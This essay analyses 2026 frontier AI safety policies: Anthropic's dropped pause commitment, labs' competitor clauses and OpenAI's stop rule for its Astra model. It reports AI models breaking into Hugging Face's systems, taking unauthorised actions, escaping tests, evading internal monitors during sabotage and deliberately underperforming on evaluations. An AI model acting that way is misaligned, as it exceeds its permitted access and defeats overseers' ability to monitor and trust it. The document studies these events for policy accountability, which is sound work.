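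Slow government action is the weakest of the three reasons for making the change when Anthropic did. Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by February 2026, and that he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. He thought the old policy was distorting the company's work every day. He also thought that waiting to change it until the last possible moment, which might come soon, would encourage other labs to drop their own promises as soon as those promises became inconvenient.

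### What replaced it in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. For each of four kinds of dangerous ability, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

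The lists differ little for familiar biological weapons, where Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own advice. They differ a lot for models that could automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic advises every developer to make a strong argument that even the most powerful states could not steal or misuse a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do security research, keep detailed records of its AI development and test its models' behaviour, but the plan does not require it to wait until the argument is strong enough.

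Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for this. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must state whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk, and admit when a model is seriously dangerous even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger, the board and the trust must approve it too. This is a useful check on the excuse Anthropic is most likely to need, but everyone who applies it is part of the company's own governance.

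A Risk Report needs outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that an outsider would need to judge the risk. Reviewers may publish their criticisms, but they can't block a release. In his second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz objects that the policy contains no gate a model must pass before release. He also worries that Anthropic will stop preparing for a pause and so may be unable to pause when it wants to.

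The other document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Karnofsky argues that such goals can still be effective, especially when they are achievable, because people who miss them may face embarrassment, annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews.

The first eight months give him some support. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters almost three months early. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. But ten days before the first phase of a project on extreme security was due on 15 May, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. On 19 October it retired a goal on checking its models' behaviour that had been due on 1 October, acknowledging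 that it had tested its own methods less thoroughly than intended. It explained each change in public, as it had promised, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it was sensibly changing priorities or putting commercial work ahead of a goal.

### When Appendix A still calls for delay

Version 3.0 did not remove every duty to stop. Appendix A is a competitor clause, a passage that changes the lab's duties according to what its rivals do, and other labs have written their own. It can require a delay only under these conditions:

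1. Anthropic has built a highly capable model or is about to. In version 3.0 this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
2. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It must delay development and deployment until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
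3. If competitors have such a model or soon will, Anthropic looks at their safety. If there is strong evidence that all of them can make a strong argument of this kind, it must match or exceed their overall protection and delay until it can.
4. If neither of those situations applies, Appendix A requires no delay.

Under a further clause, if a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

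Both duties to delay can easily fail to apply. The first ends if a rival catches up, and the second doesn't apply if even one rival is careless. If several labs are level and one of them takes few precautions, Appendix A requires no delay, although this may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic would answer that stopping alone helps least in that case. Both duties also require "clear" or "strong" evidence, and Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to know which situation it is in.

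The duty to match careful rivals resembles the version of the two-operator example in which each company does best to keep the rule only if the other does. It can sustain a safe arrangement but can't start one. Karnofsky denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity and not as a warning. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would also take that opportunity, so his remark doesn't rule one out. His objection would be stronger if those companies preferred racing even to a pause that everyone joined.

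### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 appears to be still in force.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the test for a highly capable model; states that Anthropic may also pause in cases outside Appendix A |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers |
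| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons as a model that can replace one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Changes the test for a highly capable model again; limits the unredacted Risk Report to a group of at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

None of them restored the promise to pause. The line added in version 3.1 records that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but the company had always been free to do so.

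The changes to the definition of a highly capable model matter more, because both duties to delay depend on it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model meets the definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress runs at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and algorithms together normally produce a ninefold yearly improvement in models, that would become 81-fold.

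Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires the rate of progress to be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Suppose progress had been ninefold a year, and human researchers alone would now manage only threefold, but AI tools keep the total at ninefold. Under version 3.1 the rate has doubled, because human researchers alone would need two years to make ninefold progress. Under version 3.4 it has not, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that steady progress is little sign of that. The aim is reasonable, and the requirement partly returns to the historical comparison in version 3.0. But it also means that a lab could rely on AI for much of its research without Appendix A ever applying.

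### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky denies that the old policy ever irrevocably bound Anthropic. The company could always revise it, and had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar limits. He concedes that readers could easily get the opposite impression, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers, the requirement that led Karnofsky to want a new policy. Habryka adds that Karnofsky had always described the policy as a weaker commitment. Hubinger took the stronger position in public. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, he replied that the conditions were "very clear" and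 that the critic could not have read it. He now says he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic could not change them.

The policy's text supports Karnofsky's account, but his colleagues' behaviour supports Habryka's. Anthropic had reserved the power to release itself from the written policy, which made the policy closer to what Schelling called a vow. But people who heard from staff that the company would pause, and who supported it or took jobs there as a result, had received something much more like an ordinary promise, and none of them released Anthropic from it. Mowshowitz and Habryka argue that the company benefited from the belief that it would pause. Outsiders largely have to take Habryka's word for the private conversations he describes, but Hubinger's comment was public, and Karnofsky's concession also supports Habryka's account.

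Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right, though he believes Anthropic should stop scaling for other reasons. He wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the labs, said he had never believed in the policy.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people relied on, and that this will make agreements between labs and governments harder. He still considers it more honest to break them openly now than silently later. Williams and Freund reach a similar view by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind when the time came to pause, or kept it and used the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to play down the danger. They prefer the third option, which was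 to drop the promise and explain why. They disliked version 3.0 at first, and came to view it more favourably mainly because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They still fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra openness.

The case for an open change is strong if Anthropic was never going to pause. Karnofsky believes that no frontier lab would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, keeping the promise would have misled the public about how well protected it was. But an open change also removes whatever chance there was that the promise would hold. Williams and Freund thought a pause unlikely, but they accept that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since it would no longer be visibly breaking its word.

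### A framework on the pace of development

Anthropic returned to the question of slowing down in October 2026, this time as a decision for governments. On 19 October, it added two policy goals to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). The first is a proposal for how governments can support embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. It is due on 15 December. The second is a framework for "targeting the pace of AI development", due on 15 January 2027.

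Until then, Anthropic's policy proposals had focused on preventing the deployment of dangerous systems. It now thinks governments may have to act directly on the speed of AI development, because AI that automates its own development could outpace laws and safeguards. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that a company that blames a collective action problem for its weaker promises should push harder for rules that bind everyone, and the framework could be a step in that direction.

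The goal commits Anthropic to very little. The framework is meant to offer options for policymakers and includes no promise that the company itself will slow down. Anthropic can also meet the deadline by publishing an explanation of why it decided against making a proposal. The date may still matter, because Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and Appendix A begins to apply at roughly that level of ability.

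## Safety policies that loosen when a rival moves first

Anthropic's Appendix A is one of several such passages. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies took rivals' models into account when judging their own: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All six had signed an earlier promise that made no exception for what rivals did.

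### The Seoul promise of May 2024

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. "In the extreme", they pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The UK government highlighted this pledge in its press release.

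The commitments are looser in other respects. Each company sets its own thresholds and may base them on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, how people will use the model or other relevant factors. Approaches "may evolve", provided the companies publish their reasons. Unlike a private vow, the promise is made to someone else, but the text gives the two governments no means of enforcing it.

### The policies in force in late 2026

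OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit competitor clause of the four policies compared here. OpenAI added the clause in version 2, in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The other three policies, all from 2026, are Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models; the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*; and the framework that xAI (2026), which makes the Grok models, adopted in June.

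| Lab | Trigger | What the lab may relax | Who decides | What the lab must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival develops or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms it | The safeguards it requires in that area of capability | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | The adjustment itself, and evidence that its safeguards still exceed the rival's |
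| Google DeepMind | Another public model is about as capable and has weaker safeguards or security | Safeguards against misuse; protection of model weights | An "appropriate governance function", not named | Nothing specific to the adjustment |
| Meta | None stated, but rivals' models can affect how Meta rates its own | In effect, the rating, and with it the measures a model needs | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | A report on each release, with test results for comparable models |
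| xAI | None | Nothing on account of rivals | Nobody named | Nothing about rivals |

OpenAI's clause applies at two levels of danger. A model at the High level could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The Critical level covers new kinds of threat, and at that level OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its Astra model triggered this rule in August 2026. OpenAI may loosen its requirements only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's announcement of the clause mentioned only a rival releasing a dangerous system, but the policy also covers a system that a rival has developed and not released, which is much harder to check from outside.

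OpenAI also takes rivals into account, less visibly, when its safety group reviews any new model. The group weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the safeguards on them. The three conditions do not apply to this step. OpenAI could therefore lower its standard for sufficient safeguards because a rival was careless, without announcing the change separately, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

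Google treats rivals' weaker safeguards as one of several factors in deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, rather than covering them in a separate clause. For models that could automate AI research, it leaves that factor out when judging safeguards on their use. But for every kind of risk the policy covers, Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what protects similar models elsewhere. OpenAI, by contrast, has to stay more protective than the careless rival. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of Google's policy, calls the policy's governance section thin, and it is hard to tell from that section who would decide to accept weaker security.

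Meta has partly moved away from comparisons with rivals. Its 2025 policy rated a model as Critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an equally dangerous rival model could keep Meta's out of that category. The main test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute", which a model can do even if others would contribute as much. The older test remains as one of two routes to the Critical rating. Rivals can also still affect Meta's uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because the control group may use existing AI models. As those models improve, the extra help from Meta's model will look smaller. For some cyberattacks, however, Meta compares its model with a world without frontier AI.

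xAI has no competitor clause, but it has kept plenty of freedom. It will proceed only if it finds the risks "acceptable". In its previous policy, xAI (2025) gave some figures for this, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The 2026 policy contains no such figures. A lab that has not said where its limit lies does not need an exception to exceed it.

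### Whether the clauses fit the Seoul promise

On a strict reading, OpenAI's clause conflicts with the Seoul promise. The Seoul thresholds apply to the risks from a company's own model, which a rival's carelessness does not reduce. The three conditions do not prevent OpenAI from cutting its safeguards so far that its model's risk rises above the threshold. Releasing the model would then break the promise, even if the release added little to the world's total risk.

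A company can avoid the conflict by setting its threshold in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. A rival's careless release then raises the baseline, and a model that was over the threshold may fall below it. The least careful rival therefore determines how much the threshold restrains the company. The Seoul text seems to permit such thresholds, since it lets companies choose the factors behind them. Google's policy fits this approach most easily, because it includes the comparison in its assessment of risk.

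The companies can also point to their right to change their approach if they explain why, as OpenAI did. The clauses are therefore probably compatible with the wording of the commitments, but only because it allows so much. They are much harder to reconcile with the UK government's account of the pledge, which was that companies would not develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

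Meta's change of wording is a milder case. In its earlier policy, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The 2026 version replaced the instruction "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may still continue only if its safeguards reduce the risk enough, so the new rule implies a stop otherwise, but doesn't state it as plainly.

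### Why a lab might reasonably want an exception

If a careless lab releases a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, an attacker can use that model. Another lab that keeps blocking the same requests pays for the filters and annoys harmless customers, but may prevent very few attacks. Williams and colleagues find this argument intuitively reasonable. They mention a parallel in virus research, where people may consider the risk added by another laboratory fairly low if several already work with the same virus.

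A lab that stops altogether gives up more, including much of its influence, and may reduce the total risk just as little if rivals carry on. This was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pause commitment.

These exceptions can also be defended as candid. If a lab would loosen its safeguards anyway once a rival did, telling the public in advance would avoid the kind of misunderstanding that Anthropic's 2023 policy caused. Critics can also check whether a lab has met the conditions of a written exception. This argument supports OpenAI's clause better than Google's, since OpenAI has to announce that it is using the exception.

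Anthropic's promise to pause did not last, even though it had a limited exception for rivals. Such an exception might have protected the rest of the rule, because a lab could use it without rewriting the whole policy.

### How one exception can set off the next

Williams and colleagues doubt the assumption behind loosening, which is that the second lab's choice hardly affects the total risk. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using poorly protected models. Attackers may also combine two models with different strengths to do more damage than either would allow alone. If the careless lab later repaired its safeguards, the labs that had followed it would still be endangering the public.

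Once a second lab has loosened its safeguards, a third can cite two examples. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the lab that loosened first limits how much it can weaken its safeguards, but they could still end up well below its old standard. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could spread. One lab's defection could lead several others to loosen at once, or each could accept a small increase in risk that nobody notices. In a hypothetical case where five labs in turn each raise the total risk by 5 per cent, it ends up about 28 per cent higher, although each lab might honestly call its own contribution negligible.

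OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment helps the public hold it to account, but also gives other labs the confirmation they need to use their own exceptions. Announcing is still better than loosening in secret, because rivals would then have to guess whether OpenAI had loosened its policy, and might guess wrong.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, Fortune (2025) reported. Williams and colleagues observe that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people. Their example of virus research helps the AI labs less than it first appears to, because virus laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

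### An invented example: one lab watching four rivals

A competitor clause can also lead a lab to loosen its policy when no rival has done anything wrong, because the lab may misjudge a rival's model. In May 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and a rival's model is harder to assess. Rivals keep some safeguards confidential, and their published results may exaggerate what a model can do or come from tests that are hard to compare.

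Suppose a lab may loosen its rule if it believes that any one of four rivals has crossed a danger line without proper safeguards. In fact none has. For each rival, there is a 10 per cent chance in any year that the lab will wrongly believe it has, and the four errors are independent. The chance of avoiding all four errors is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The chance that the lab loosens its rule by mistake is therefore

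1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent.

Over three years it rises to 72 per cent. Suppose the lab has to verify a belief before acting on it, and verification catches some of the errors.

| False beliefs that verification catches | Remaining chance of error per rival | Chance of a mistaken loosening in one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| Half | 5% | 19% | 46% |
| Four in five | 2% | 8% | 22% |
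| 39 in 40 | 0.25% | 1% | 3% |

Verification has to be very good before the lab can rely on the rule for several years. The lab could also loosen its safeguards only when it believes that at least two rivals have crossed the line, which would reduce the yearly chance of a mistake to about 5 per cent even without verification. But it would then have to keep its full safeguards when only one rival really had crossed, which is the case the exception is meant for.

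The yearly chance of at least one error also depends on whether the errors are independent. It would be only 10 per cent if all four beliefs came from the same faulty source and were wrong together, and 40 per cent if no two errors ever happened in the same year. But a faulty source that misled one lab could easily mislead others, so several might loosen their policies at once.

The risk of loosening by mistake grows when every lab's policy lets it loosen if a rival does so first. With five labs each watching the other four, there are 20 beliefs that could be wrong. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong in a year, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one lab loosens by mistake that year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If verification catches four in five of these errors, the chance falls to 33 per cent. After the first mistake, the other labs can loosen without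 any error of their own, because a rival really has weakened its safeguards.

OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" what a rival has done is therefore one of the most important parts of its clause, but OpenAI does not explain how it would confirm this. Williams and colleagues found no explanation in other companies' policies either. They note that companies have sometimes worked together on tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and that this could help. Such tests can show whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but they reveal much less about how well a rival protects its weights or what it is developing in private. An outsider could probably establish those things only with access to the rival's offices and systems.

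## OpenAI's Astra: a stop rule is triggered in August 2026

OpenAI's stop rule depends on its own models, which it can test directly, whereas using the competitor clause in the same document would require it to find out what a rival had built. When Astra triggered the stop rule in August 2026, OpenAI halted some of the work on the model and held back its largest training run. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached the most dangerous level in its safety policy.

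### What OpenAI promised for the Critical level

The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, covers three kinds of dangerous ability: making biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

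A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's instruction for such a model is to "halt further development" until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this lets OpenAI end the halt once it has set out what the safeguards must be, before it has finished building them. A separate passage largely prevents this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. It is unclear whether the halt covers only that model or its successors too.

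When Astra triggered the stop rule, OpenAI had not published the standard it would have to meet to end a halt. The framework's example safeguards apply only to the High level. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not do so in time.

As with the competitor clause, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on the decision, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse the decision, but the framework gives nobody outside the company that power.

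### From the July incident to the September release

During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let the jobs resume one by one as it secured them. For two weeks it also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores on its attempts.

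The first warning about Astra itself came on 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in the model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and promised to have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier lab had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

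OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave a fuller account. It disclosed the two-week pause and reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller-scale training continued. A significant number of Astra jobs were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. Most of its other research and its products continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

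The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI disclosed this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026), which refers to "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused", almost certainly the one it had put on hold. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In the same post, it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, after outperforming its predecessor on tests and finding previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. It also said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

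OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, says that a limited set of organisations got it that day, and that software developers and subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise versions of ChatGPT were to follow within days. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the first customers belonged to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving cyber defenders wider access. At launch, Astra would help people review and repair code but refused more advanced work, such as writing an attack to prove that a flaw was real.

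### Which pauses the rule required

The two-week training pause was the most dramatic step, but the stop rule probably did not cause it. In its September post, OpenAI says it paused after the Hugging Face incident because it needed time to secure its training systems. The August post is less clear, because there OpenAI gives both the incident and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. Neither post gives the dates. If the pause began soon after the incident, part of it was over before anyone at OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical.

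The framework contains no instruction to pause after an incident. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working, it has promised only to check the evidence and review the safeguards.

| What OpenAI did | When | Apparent reason | Whether the written rule required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or reach the internet | Straight after the July incident | The incident | No |
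| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | After the incident | Mainly the incident | No |
| Stopped Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements | From 7 August | Astra's test results | Yes, if a possible Critical model counts |
| Held back its largest run | Until 28 August | Both | Yes, if a possible Critical model counts and the halt covers its successors |
| Delayed Astra's release | Until 3 September | Astra's test results | Yes, until the safeguards were sufficient |

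The conditions in the last column matter because OpenAI did not formally find Astra to be Critical until 1 September. If the duty to halt began only then, it did not stop any work, because OpenAI was already satisfied with its safeguards and the largest run, for future versions of Astra, had been going for four days.

OpenAI behaved as though the duty began on 7 August. That is the more natural reading, since the framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. But some Astra training continued in August because it already met the stricter requirements. To comply fully, OpenAI would have had to specify a Critical standard almost at once. The security requirements it announced on 7 August may count as one, although on 18 August it was still describing requirements it had "defined and started implementing" over the previous weeks.

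### The cost of stopping and the competition

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a sum of money. The only figure it gave was for its expanded monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates this by describing it as a fifth of the machine, because the figure applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. The figure also varies a lot from job to job.

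A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the monitoring costs directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But OpenAI warned customers that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems.

It is hard to say how long the rule delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date before the pause. The rule delayed the release by at most 27 days after 7 August, and ordinary testing would have taken some of that time anyway. The announcement may also have helped OpenAI commercially, since warning that a model might be dangerously capable also advertises its capabilities.

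OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5.1 when Astra appeared, according to Sriram (2026), in *OpenAI launches its most powerful GPT 6 Astra AI*. OpenAI's launch page compares Astra with that model and others already available, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra beat Fable 5.1 on most of the tests where the page gives scores for both, but it scored lower on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests (61.2 against 65.7). Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, saw Astra as OpenAI's direct competitor to Fable and noted that the two cost the same.

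Constellation Research judged that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of model releases, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative. OpenAI therefore had a strong commercial reason to keep the stop short. This motive doesn't show that OpenAI cut its safety work short, and in its announcements the company never cited rivals' releases as a reason for its own or invoked the competitor clause.

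### The case that the rule held

OpenAI published its doubts within a day, before it was sure that Astra was Critical. It also stopped work that failed the new requirements, including many jobs on the model it was about to sell. It says it restarted the largest run only after the new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI could have spent August collecting evidence and declared Astra Critical only when the safeguards were ready, and outsiders would have had no way of knowing.

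Astra's test results also support the decision to release it. When OpenAI tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed another test after the July incident to measure whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. Astra never did, while Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 per cent of tests according to the 1 September post and 48 per cent according to the launch page two days later. OpenAI does not explain the difference on either page. The pause may have contributed little to these improvements, because OpenAI attributes them partly to long-running research and to changes in the earliest stage of training.

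OpenAI also initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra reached Critical because it could find unknown flaws and build attacks on them. If its refusals hold up, ordinary subscribers did not get the abilities the rule was meant to contain.

The stop was short, but that does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. It had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in that area, so some of the work was already done. Anthropic did not have to stop in May 2025 because it finished its safeguards in time. OpenAI's rule was meant to pause its work, whereas a turnaround time usually ends a summit attempt. A closer parallel is the 1996 IMAX team, which went down to wait for better conditions and reached the summit two weeks later.

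### The case that it bent

The film team, however, could not set the standard for good weather on the mountain. After its rule was triggered, OpenAI set the standard for resuming work and judged whether it had met that standard. Rob Hall similarly left the choice between a one o'clock and a two o'clock turnaround until summit day. OpenAI had fixed its trigger in advance, which Hall apparently had not, but it had left open how much protection would be enough to continue.

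This makes OpenAI's compliance very hard to check. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the attempts to trick it, but did not state in the September post what score it had required. About one attempt in twelve got past the model's own refusals, leaving other safeguards to catch it. That may well be adequate, but if OpenAI had published a required score in 2025, outsiders could have seen whether Astra met a standard set in advance or the company chose one that Astra could already meet.

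OpenAI had also just misjudged another of its models. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it had not used them in its own research. This mistake may make OpenAI more careful next time, but the July incident is also a good reason to want someone else to check its judgement in September.

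The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for such checks, in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute matters less than it might, because the framework allowed the chief executive to overrule the team anyway.

Astra had a known weakness at release, which OpenAI disclosed. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol. Astra also did well enough on its cyber tests to trigger the rule, so it evidently did not hide its abilities there.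 But the rule depends on those tests, so a later model that deliberately underperformed could cross the threshold unnoticed.

OpenAI probably followed the wording of its framework, judging by the evidence it has published. That is only weak evidence that the framework constrained it, because the wording let OpenAI decide when it had done enough. The July break-in would very likely have led to tighter security and some delay even without a written rule. The rule's most plausible separate effect is that OpenAI had to say publicly that Astra might be Critical and then defend releasing it.

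### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI concluded that the framework needed to change and promised in its post of 18 August to "evolve" it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after the post and released Astra six days later, before publishing any new text.

On 28 September, OpenAI described part of its thinking in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI now believes a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

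Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may generally keep developing a model until it finds that the model has reached a Critical threshold. Requiring a safety case before development continues would reverse that default, so doubt about a model's abilities would count against continuing. The requirement would work more like a climbing permit than a turnaround time, although OpenAI might still decide for itself whether it had met the requirement.

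On 18 November OpenAI published another account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, after learning in July that isolating them was not enough. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December, more than three months after promising one.

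Until it does, the April 2025 text also governs the other two areas, where the instruction to halt is almost identical. For AI research, one sign of a Critical model is that it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The framework contains no Critical standard there either, so OpenAI would again have to write one after the rule was triggered.

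## Anthropic's training pauses of 2026

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, so it no longer had a rule like OpenAI's that could trigger a pause. It had apparently never paused while the commitment was in force, but it paused twice later that year. In the summer it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, and in November it postponed training its next model until January.

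### The summer pause

Anthropic disclosed the first pause around the start of September, about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own. The pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July, including one in which an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions during a security test (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic asked METR to review the incidents and built a system that monitors a model as it works and ends the task if the model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

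Some people in the industry instead credited an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Neither explanation is complete. Google and Meta also had models escape from tests that summer, as Johnson notes, and some of their employees signed the letter, but only OpenAI had disclosed a training pause before Anthropic did.

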